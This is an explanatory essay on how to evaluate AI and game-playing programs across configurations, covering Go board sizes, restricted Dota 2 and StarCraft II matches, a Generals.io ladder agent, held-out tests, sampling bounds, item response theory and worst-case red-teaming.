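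A developer who signed as Magnus thought this problem would shrink dramatically if playouts made fewer local mistakes. He didn't expect fixed patterns to achieve this, and wanted programs to learn during the game which moves were critical. In another message, he argued that deeper search would help a program avoid messy positions, even more so on 19×19 than on 9×9.

Both sides were partly right. The search method did carry over to the 19×19 board, where it took programs from kyu to dan ranks. But by 2011 some developers suspected that it would not get past 5 or 6 dan on KGS without a new idea, and programs were still at about 6 dan in 2015. In October of that year AlphaGo, which added deep networks to the search, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 without a handicap. The following March it beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional, 4–1.

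### The best program on each board

Even if programs are much weaker against people on one board than on the other, they could still rank in the same order on both. Results from the Computer Olympiad, a regular tournament for game-playing programs, give a rough check on whether they do. The site computer-go.info names the winners on both boards for 11 Olympiads between 2003 and 2016.

| Year | 9×9 winner | 19×19 winner |
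|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Aya | GNU Go |
| 2005 | Go Intellect | HandTalk |
| 2006 | Crazy Stone | GNU Go |
| 2007 | Steenvreter | MoGo |
| 2008 | Many Faces of Go | Many Faces of Go |
| 2009 | Fuego | Zen |
| 2010 | MyGoFriend | Erica |
| 2011, 2013 and 2015 | Zen | Zen |
| 2016 | Abakus | Zen |

The same program won on both boards in only four of the 11 years, and in three of those it was Zen. Board size made little difference to who won when one program was well ahead of the field, but when several were close, winning on 9×9 was a poor predictor of winning on 19×19.

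However, different winners on the two board sizes do not prove a rank reversal. In 2006, eleven programs entered on 9×9 and six on 19×19, so some of the small-board entrants may not have played on the large board. A tournament also has so few games that luck can decide it. Still, Crazy Stone used the new search, while GNU Go relied on knowledge its developers had written mostly for the large board, which plausibly explains the 2006 result.

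Very small boards can hide differences in strength. The Monte Carlo program Lazarus, using about a million playouts per move, scored 50 percent against GNU Go in 50 games on 5×5. It won every game as Black and lost every game as White, as happens when both programs play well enough for colour to decide the result. With the same number of playouts, it scored 92 percent in 39 games on 7×7.

Correlating players' ratings in two formats would use the whole field instead of only the winners. One could do this for chess engines in standard chess and Chess960, or for people playing Go on 9×9 and 19×19 boards. But if the players range from beginners to champions, ratings in almost any two related formats will correlate strongly because the beginners lose at both, so a high correlation wouldn't show that the top ten rank in the same order.

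### Restricted matches in Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Matches in complex video games have often used a simplified version of the game. In Dota 2, two teams of five compete, and each player chooses a hero with different abilities. OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. The match allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and excluded summons and illusions, which let a player control extra units.

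The match format allowed 17 of the 117 heroes, or 15 percent. There are about 4.9 million ways to fill the two teams from 17 heroes and about 2×10^16 from all 117, so the format allowed less than a billionth of the possible line-ups. The result shows that OpenAI Five could beat the best human team within this format, but not how well it would have played with or against the other 100 heroes.

OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days, in an event called Arena, with the same limited heroes. OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of 7,257 competitive games. These games tested it against many more styles of play than its two games against OG, although most of the opponents were much weaker. Its 42 losses came against 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once. Repeat wins would be unlikely if every team had a 0.6 percent chance in each game, so these teams were probably either much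 better than the rest or had found an approach that worked.

Two other results suggest that the choice of heroes mattered. In an exhibition in August 2018, an earlier version won two games against a team of strong players, then lost a third in which the audience chose its heroes from the permitted pool. OpenAI also tried training with up to 25 heroes, and estimated that the program played at the level of the top 5 percent of players with the added heroes but was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match against OG. More training might have closed the gap, but the program was weaker with 25 heroes than with 17.

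DeepMind's AlphaStar had a similar start in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player commands one of three races with different units. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. All ten games were on one map with both sides playing Protoss, one of the nine possible combinations of AlphaStar's race and its opponent's. TLO normally played another race, Zerg, so his results are even weaker evidence of AlphaStar's strength against a Protoss specialist.

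AlphaStar's interface also let it see everything visible to its side at once, while a person has to move a camera around the map. A version that had to use the camera lost to MaNa in a live game in January 2019. That version had trained for only a week, and one game is little evidence, so the loss does not show how much the wider view had helped.

Later in 2019, AlphaStar played on the game's public European ladder with a camera view, on several maps and with all three races. DeepMind reported that the program was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked players, with ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three were in Grandmaster, the ladder's top league, but Protoss was 440 points above Zerg, so the Protoss rating alone would have overstated the program's strength with the other races.

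AlphaStar used a separately trained network for each race, so the ladder results are good evidence that the training method worked for all three, but they do not show that a network trained as Protoss could play Zerg. They also do not confirm the claim from the first matches, because the best professionals could still be stronger than a program that ranks above 99.8 percent of players.

### A ladder record from 2026

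Generals.io is an online strategy game played on a grid. Each player starts with one cell, called the general, and builds an army. A player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Players can see only their own territory and the cells around it. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics cards, then ran it on the public one-on-one ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026.

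The analysis covers 173,776 ranked games among 14,616 players. The agent played 1,147 of these games and won 82.5 percent. It came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped with the two months. The site's ratings depend partly on hidden values, so Straka and colleagues recalculated everyone's rating from the full set of games. The agent ranked first under all six methods they used, three versions of Elo and three of a newer system called OpenSkill.

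The size of its lead is less certain than its rank. In Elo, the constant that sets how far each game moves a rating also determines how many recent games the rating reflects. The researchers estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the ratings many times from randomly chosen days of play.

| Elo constant | Recent games reflected | Agent's lead | Chance that another player is at least level |
|---|---|---|---|
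| 10 | About 40 | 154 | 0.3% |
| 20 | About 20 | 137 | 6% |
| 40 | About 10 | 156 | 25% |

The lead is almost the same in every row, but when a rating reflects only ten games, a short winning streak can lift another player to the top. The low constant is better here because the aim is to measure strength over two months, not form in the last few days.

Direct results support the ranking. Over all their games up to 20 September, the agent beat the two highest-rated people 189–67 and 32–18. It won 70 percent of its games against people with a site rating of at least 100 and 88 percent against those below 80. Even a superhuman program can lose to much lower-rated players, because the opponent's starting place is hidden and a lucky discovery can decide a game. The figures don't show how much of the 12 percent loss rate against players below 80 came from such luck and how much from a weakness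 that some opponents knew how to exploit.

Each game takes place on a new random map with sides of 17 to 23 cells. Mountains block about a fifth of the cells, and the generals start at least 17 steps apart. The agent had trained on maps of the same kind. Its record is therefore a good test of play on new maps from a familiar generator, similar to testing on new CoinRun levels, but not of zero-shot transfer to a different kind of map. Straka and colleagues group the results by the opponent's rating, so the averages could hide poor play on one type of map.

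The researchers trained and tested the agent only in one-against-one games, although Generals.io also has two-against-two and free-for-all modes and their simulator supports both. Those modes need different skills, because partners have to coordinate and, in a free-for-all, several players can attack the leader at once. First place on the two-player ladder is no evidence of how well the agent would do in either mode.

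### Who plays, and what they learn

A ladder average gives most weight to the opponents who play most often. One person, using three accounts, played 249 of the Generals.io agent's 1,147 games, and another played 130, which together make up a third of the record. AlphaStar's opponents had opted in but did not know when they were facing it, so it was hard for them to prepare against the program or study its habits between games.

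Organisers also adjust the conditions to make a match interesting. In November 2015, the program DolBaram played three games against Lian Xiao, a 7-dan professional, and the handicap changed by one stone after each game. DolBaram lost with four stones, lost with five and won with six. This rule pushes the score towards even regardless of the program's strength, so the handicap is more informative than the number of wins. The programs in these matches had often just won a tournament, and some will have owed that win partly to luck.

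Results can change as opponents learn. In 1995 HandTalk, then one of the best Go programs, won two of three games with a 13-stone handicap against young players of about amateur 6-dan strength. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur about ten ranks weaker, gave it 17 stones and won. Wedd thinks the main reason was that Gailly had spent many games studying its weaknesses, although he may also have faced a weaker version. (The introduction to Wedd's list gives the handicap as 20 stones, but its table gives 17.)

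People may also have learned quickly from playing MoGo on 9×9 at the 2009 Taiwan Open. Whenever a player and MoGo each won at least one game against the other, the player lost the first game and won the rest. Wedd suggests that experience from the first game or discussions with other players may explain this.

He thought learned exploits were less of a problem for Monte Carlo programs, because their moves are partly random and an opponent can't count on the same blunder every time. The ring attack that people later used against KataGo did not depend on such repetition.

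The Generals.io agent's most frequent opponent won only 65 of their 249 games during the two months. This is better evidence of robustness than 249 games against different strangers would be, because a repeat opponent has more time to find a weakness. It is still weaker evidence than a deliberate attack would provide, since KataGo had years of public play before anyone trained a program to beat it.

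## Designing tests that cover more than one configuration

A ladder record covers whatever configurations happen to come up. Testers can choose the configurations instead, and the right choice depends on what they need to prove.

### What high and low scores prove

A high score, repeated often enough to rule out luck, proves that a program can play that well on that configuration, even if it fails on others. For example, KataGo can beat professionals, although amateurs can beat it with the ring attack. But a score is evidence about other configurations only if something connects them to the one tested, such as random sampling or a tested formula like the one Jones fitted for Hex.

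A low score proves less, even about its own configuration. It sets only a lower limit on the program's ability, because a better interface, more search or a clearer prompt might have raised it. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

Before concluding from a low score that a program lacks ability, a tester has to rule out other explanations. Suppose a language model fails to win a chess ending with a king and queen against a lone king. The tester can check the interface with a control task that uses the same inputs and outputs but needs hardly any skill, such as naming the piece on a given square and submitting any legal move. If the model does this reliably, misreading the board is an unlikely cause of the failure.

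The tester can increase the search budget or reasoning effort tenfold, and then tenfold again. If the score is still rising, the test stopped too early. A score that stays flat is much better evidence of inability than a single low score. Having several people write prompts independently makes it less likely that one bad prompt caused the failure.

Testers can't try every prompt or interface, so "the model can't do this" means only that it failed under the conditions they tried. Their report should list those conditions.

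The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of attempts gets a low score, but someone who can make ten independent attempts and check the results has about a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

### Held-out configurations

A held-out configuration is one that the developers did not use to train or adjust the program. Delfosse and colleagues argue that researchers should judge game-playing agents on held-out variations, as is common elsewhere in machine learning. Testers hold configurations out to prevent memorised answers from raising the score and to see whether a skill carries over to a different configuration.

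Keeping a test secret keeps its answers out of the training data, but the secret items can still be of the same kind as public ones, like new CoinRun levels that all have the coin at the right-hand end. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme in July 2026 that tests AI models on datasets their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

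A hidden test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers run fifty versions of a program on the same hidden set and release the one that scores best, they have partly fitted the program to that set without ever seeing it. A second hidden set, used only once, gives a fairer final score.

Held-out configurations also differ in how far they are from the tested ones. If a tester has scores for 9×9, 11×11 and 15×15 boards, predicting the score on 13×13 is interpolation, because 13×13 lies between tested sizes. Predicting the score on 19×19 is extrapolation, which is riskier because the trend may change beyond the largest board tested. Neumann and Gros found such a change in Oware, where playing strength rose smoothly with network size and then fell.

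Holding out random configurations mostly tests interpolation, since nearly every one has close neighbours among the rest. To test extrapolation, a tester has to hold out a whole group, such as the largest boards or every map of one type.

When several features vary, a configuration can be within the tested range on each feature and still combine values that were never tested together. For example, a test might include small maps with many enemies and large maps with few, but no large maps with many.

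### Reporting each configuration separately

A useful report gives the score and the number of games for each configuration. It also includes the average and spread of the scores, the worst result, and any pairs of programs whose order reverses between configurations. Readers can then calculate their own average, giving more weight to the configurations they expect to encounter.

The tester should replay a program's worst map with new games and report the new result, because the lowest of many scores may be low by chance. If a program's true win rate is 80 percent on each of 20 maps and it plays 30 games per map, its lowest score will typically be about two-thirds. An apparent rank reversal should also be retested with new games, especially if the tester found it by comparing many pairs of programs.

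Two programs with the same average score can also fail on very different problems. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, propose a measure of generality that is high when a program does well on easy problems and fails mainly on hard ones. Their example is a calculator that can multiply only even numbers, which nobody would call general. An ordinary calculator fails on numbers too long for its display, but people still call it general because its failures depend on difficulty.

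An average can also hide whether failures are repeatable. NIST's *New Report*, the February 2026 announcement of NIST AI 800-3, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83 percent. One set is about small tables of data, and the other is about whether arguments are logically valid. The models' results were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same table question than at the same logic question, but varied more from one table question to another.

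If a model always fails on the same questions, testers can find out what those questions have in common. If it fails on a question only some of the time, a user may get better results by asking several times and taking the most common answer.

### How many configurations to sample

Random sampling can put a limit on how often a program fails. If it fails on a share p of configurations, the chance that n random draws all succeed is

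chance of no failures = (1 − p)^n

A program that fails on 5 percent of configurations has a 0.95^60, or 4.6 percent, chance of passing all 60 in a random sample, and a program that fails more often has a smaller chance. If a program passes all 60, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 5 percent. A single failure in the 60 raises that limit to about 7.7 percent.

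| Random configurations, all passed | Upper limit on failure rate | Chance of missing a 1% failure rate | Chance of missing a 0.1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% | 99% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 55% | 94% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost 0 | 5% |

The third column shows why 60 draws are not enough to find rare failures. If 1 percent of configurations fail, a 60-draw test misses them all more often than not. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* reports large errors for Leela on only 0.09 percent of random chess boards without pawns. A tester would need about 3,300 such boards to have a 95 percent chance of finding one of these errors.

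The limit applies only to configurations drawn the same way as the tested ones. A limit calculated from sixty random Generals.io maps with sides of 17 to 23 cells doesn't apply to a map with sides of 40. Sixty hand-picked maps don't give a limit, because the calculation assumes random draws.

Playing more games on each configuration does not make up for testing too few configurations. Suppose a program wins half its games overall, but its win rate varies between maps with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 1,000 games on each of 20 random maps, the 95 percent margin of error for its overall win rate is about 4.4 points. With one game on each of 600 random maps, the margin is 4.0 points. The second test is slightly more precise even though it uses 600 games instead of 20,000. However, it gives almost no information about any particular map.

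NIST similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider set of questions the test represents. The margin of error is larger for generalized accuracy because a different selection of questions could have given a different result. In NIST's analysis of 22 language models, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A leaderboard can therefore rank two models correctly on its own questions without showing which is better on similar ones.

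If an opponent chooses the configuration, the limit that random sampling puts on the failure rate is irrelevant. A program that fails on one configuration in 10,000 has a 99.4 percent chance of passing 60 random tests. It could still lose every game to an opponent who knows the bad configuration and can bring it about, much as KataGo's opponents do with rings.

### Predicting scores from features

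Nobody can test every configuration, so researchers have tried to predict the results of the tests they don't run. Many of their methods build on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Its simplest version gives each program an ability θ and each configuration a difficulty β, and estimates both from past results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

A program with ability 1 has a 73 percent chance of success on a configuration of difficulty 0 and a 27 percent chance on one of difficulty 2. Elo ratings use the same kind of curve, with an opponent in place of the configuration.

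This version assumes that a program with more ability has a better chance of success on every configuration, so it rules out rank reversals. A more flexible version multiplies θ − β by a number called the discrimination, which differs between configurations. On a configuration with negative discrimination, weak programs succeed more often than strong ones.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, who applied this method to collections of video games, argue that a well-chosen set of problems should not contain any with negative discrimination. Removing such a configuration makes sense when a faulty scoring rule caused the negative discrimination. But if the configuration is fair, removing it makes the test look more consistent by hiding a real rank reversal.

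Item response theory estimates a configuration's difficulty from the results of programs that have tried it, so it can't predict results on a configuration that no program has tried. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by predicting difficulty from a task's features. The study used public results from four benchmarks of programming tasks, not games. Each AI agent was a language model in a scaffold (another name for a harness).

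They first estimated the difficulty of tasks agents had already tried. They then fitted a linear formula to predict those difficulties from the problem statement, the reference solution, the tests that check an answer, and the code the agent has to change. For some versions of the formula, a language model turned this material into 15 scores, such as how easily someone could verify a solution. Finally, they predicted which agents would solve tasks they had left out of the fitting.

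They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The baseline in the table uses only past success rates, and the other rows show the best of three versions of the formula.

| What the researchers held out | SWE-bench Pro | GSO |
|---|---|---|
| Some tasks, baseline | 0.66 | 0.72 |
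| Some tasks, with features | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| The whole benchmark, baseline | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| The whole benchmark, with features | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Predictions were less accurate for a whole new benchmark, as expected when extrapolating. But the baseline also got worse, and the features improved on it by at least as much as before. The features were therefore still useful outside the tested range, although with an AUC of 0.70, many individual predictions were wrong. When the researchers fitted an item response theory model to all the results, including those it was supposed to predict, the AUC was about 0.91. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* reports a similar figure, 0.937, for pairs of agents and tasks whose results were already known. Both figures measure how well the model fits known results, so they don't show how accurately it would predict new ones.

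*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) also warns that an estimated difficulty can reflect how strict the grading is, how familiar the task is, and noise. For example, a configuration may look hard only because its scoring rejects good answers.

Ge and colleagues also modelled each agent's ability as the sum of one number for the language model and another for the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, this gave an AUC of 0.93 for new pairings of models and scaffolds that had appeared separately in the training data, compared with 0.85 for a baseline that used each task's average success rate. So in these coding tests, a good scaffold helped different models by roughly similar amounts. In Kolasani and colleagues' chess tests, by contrast, removing the list of legal moves hurt Grok 3 Mini but not o4-mini. Ge and colleagues warn that adding the two numbers may stop working as companies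 train models together with specialised scaffolds.

A single ability number can't show what a program is bad at. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rated the demands of 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. A language model gave most of the ratings, which run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high demand). A system with an ability of 2 on one scale will probably fail a question that demands 4 on that scale, even if its other abilities exceed the question's demands.

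Researchers trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models. The average AUC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. Predicting from a model's average score alone gives an AUC of 0.5, because every question gets the same chance of a correct answer. The researchers attribute the decline to the many combinations of demands missing from their collection of questions. The collection also had too few very hard questions to locate the limits of the strongest models, all of which date from early 2025 or before.

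### Measurement layouts

A measurement layout is a more detailed model in which researchers specify how each feature of a task affects each of a program's abilities. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) used one on Animal-AI, a 3D environment where agents have to find and reach a reward.

The results covered 68 agents on 69 tasks, which differed in the reward's size, its distance, and whether it was to the left, to the right or behind the agent. The layout described each agent by its navigation ability, visual ability, preference for left or right, and level of unexplained noise. It multiplied the chance of seeing the reward by the chance of reaching it, because good navigation can't make up for not seeing the reward. If both chances are 70 percent, the chance of success before noise is 49 percent.

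Burden and colleagues repeatedly held out a random fifth of the tasks and predicted the results. For agents that succeeded on 20 to 70 percent of tasks, predictions based on the layout were more accurate than those based on the agent's average score. Using the layout improved predictions less for agents that nearly always succeeded or failed, whose average score already predicted results well.

Nobody knew the real agents' true abilities, so the researchers split into two teams for a second experiment. One team invented 30 agents and simulated their results on tasks that test whether an agent understands that hidden objects still exist. The other team tried to work out each agent's strengths and weaknesses from the results alone and described about 75 percent of them correctly.

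One invented agent passed 95 percent of tasks without lava and 10 percent of tasks with it. Predictions for this agent were graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance of passing and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so lower is better. The layout's predictions scored 0.067, compared with 0.250 for predictions from the agent's average pass rate. Predictions from the agent's true pass rates with and without lava would score about 0.07, so the layout's predictions were about as accurate as possible.

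The method was much less useful when something other than the layout caused the failure. Another agent failed when a strongly green object hid the reward. The layout features did not include colour, and the method's Brier score of 0.109 was slightly worse than the 0.103 from using the average. The second team also failed to identify two "fraudster" agents, which went to the place where they had last seen the reward. That strategy worked on nearly all the tasks, so the results made the agents look as if they understood hidden objects.

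Predictions from features are good for measuring how known differences affect a score but poor for discovering unknown weaknesses, which limits their use for safety. Before the attack on KataGo, a list of features for Go would probably have included board size, handicap and search budget, but few people would have thought to include large rings of stones.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, compare AI tests to the high jump. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that they cleared 85 percent of past attempts, because the percentage depends on how high the bars were. They also argue that a weaker system with systematic failures can be easier to use than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because people can check the weaker system's work where it is likely to be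 wrong.

Prunty and colleagues applied the idea by profiling six AI systems on 18 abilities and asking 410 employees which abilities mattered for their work. The results show how well a system's strengths match a job, but not whether it is good enough to do the job. They therefore recommend using the results to choose what to try in a pilot rather than to replace the pilot.

### Capability assessment

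Companies and governments use tests to decide what an AI system can safely do, and different claims need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The system can do this task in these conditions | Repeated success on one configuration |
| It usually succeeds on tasks of this kind | A random sample of tasks, with a margin of error |
| It will succeed on larger or different tasks | A trend that has correctly predicted held-out groups |
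| It can't do this task | Low scores with many interfaces, budgets and prompts |
| Nobody can make it fail | A proof, or a long and unsuccessful search for failures, which gives only partial support |

Official guidance covers the top of this table better than the bottom. In 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI tests as only beginning to emerge. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that study AI testing, leaves out how to interpret results and red-team testing, in which testers look for ways to make a system fail. Following such guidance can make a score more reliable, but it doesn't show whether a low score means inability or whether a high-scoring system would still score high under attack.

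Elicitation is the effort to get a system's best performance. Testers may give the model its earlier reasoning, allow more time, add tools or try other prompts. If users will be able to fine-tune the model, testers should also try fine-tuning it, because this can quickly improve a poor zero-shot score, as it did on 13×13 boards for Gao and colleagues' 9×9 Hex network.

Elicitation can also produce a score that is too high. Suppose a program's true success rate is 50 percent with each of ten harnesses, and a tester tries each harness on the same 30 tasks. The best of the ten scores will be about 64 percent on average, by chance. The tester can avoid this by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another.

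Testing many configurations is expensive. Ge and colleagues put the cost of running one agent on SWE-bench Verified at 350 to 500 dollars. At those prices, testing a model on every combination of five harnesses, four reasoning budgets and three prompts takes 60 runs and costs 21,000 to 30,000 dollars, not including any search for deliberate attacks.

Adaptive testing can reduce the cost. After each result, the tester updates the estimate of the agent's ability and chooses a task the agent has about a 50 percent chance of passing, because those results are the most informative. Ge and colleagues started from an estimate based on the agent's language model and scaffold. Before any tests, it was as accurate as an estimate from about ten randomly chosen tasks, but this advantage had mostly disappeared after 40 tasks. The method assumes that a single number describes the agent's ability, so the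 tasks it skips to save money could have revealed an unexpected weakness.

### When an average is enough

For many uses, a broad average is the right measure. Someone who plans to use a coding agent on thousands of varied tasks, and can easily discard its failures, cares mainly about how many it will solve. If the test tasks are a fair sample of that work, the average estimates that number directly. A worst-case search would take more effort and might lead the user to reject a useful system because of a task they will never encounter.

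Some evidence also suggests that averages help people choose between systems. Zhou and colleagues say that averages extrapolate to an extent for this purpose, even though they can't predict results on single questions. Item response theory also fits coding results well, which suggests that much of the variation comes from some agents being better overall and some tasks being harder overall. But this fit may come mostly from large differences, such as those between old and new models, so it is weaker evidence that two leading models will keep the same order on every kind of task.

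Averages leave out other things users care about. In response to NIST's draft guidance, researchers at Princeton University called accuracy necessary but insufficient. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, using twelve measures of reliability. They describe their findings as preliminary but consistent with a growing number of reports that AI agents do worse in real use than on benchmarks.

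### When safety depends on the worst case

The argument for averages fails when one failure can do great harm or when someone benefits from causing it. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses has a success rate of 99.999 percent, but it will fail about ten times in a million uses. A claim that a system is safe against attackers is about its worst case, so the evidence has to come from someone trying to find that case.

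A long enough search will find a fault in almost any system, so if any failure counted against a system, almost nothing would pass. Testers therefore need to judge how much harm a failure would do, how much effort it takes to cause, and whether a real attacker could create the conditions for it. For example, a failure in a chess position that no opponent could force matters less than KataGo's failure against the ring attack.

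A search also needs a way to recognise failures, which is difficult when nobody knows the right answer. Consistency checks, like those on Leela's chess evaluations, can also help outside games. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* applied them to GPT-4's forecasts and found that it sometimes predicted a worse sporting record for a later year than for an earlier one, although a record can only improve.

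According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's ARIA programme tests whether a model performs as advertised, uses red-teaming to look for misuse and runs field tests that observe people using the system in realistic situations. Red-teaming can find a serious failure, such as a vulnerability to attack that field testing may miss, but it doesn't show how often the failure occurs. Field testing can estimate how often ordinary users meet problems.

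The value of a search that finds no weaknesses depends on how hard the testers tried, so they should report how much computing they used, what access they had to the system and whether they adapted their attacks to its defences. The main attacks on KataGo used at least 5 percent as much computing as KataGo's training, so a failed search using 0.1 percent as much would have been very weak evidence that KataGo was safe.
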